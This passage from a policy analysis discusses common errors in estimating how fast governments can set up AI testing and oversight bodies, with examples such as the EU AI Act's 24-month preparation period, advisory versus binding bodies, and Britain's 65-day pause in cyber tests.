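An observed lag shows how long one government took with a particular budget and level of support. The most common error among pessimists is to treat it as a minimum. Lawmakers chose the AI Act's 24-month preparation period, and the Americans took less time than Britain to publish a pre-release test, so neither the 24 months nor Britain's time shows how fast anyone could have gone. The figures in the fast column of the table above aren't minimums either, and a government acting in an emergency might beat some of them.

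Optimists more often count a testing body as capacity from the day a government announces it, even though building one takes longer. Requests for information can mislead in a similar way, because asking a company about its security takes far less authority than making it change a model.

An estimate for a binding body will be far too short if it is based on advisory bodies, because companies and governments have much more reason to resist a body that can stop a product than one that writes reports. The lag for an advisory body, such as the 6.5 months for Bengio's group, is therefore useful only for estimating the technical track.

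Analysts also tend to ignore capacity that bodies have lost. A list of founding dates would show the American and British institutes in place throughout 2026, though each lost some capacity that year. Britain's 65-day pause in its riskiest cyber tests lasted about half of the four-month doubling time. Because such losses can come when a body is most needed, anyone planning a new one should allow time to recover from them, or pay for a second testing team that doesn't depend on the same government.
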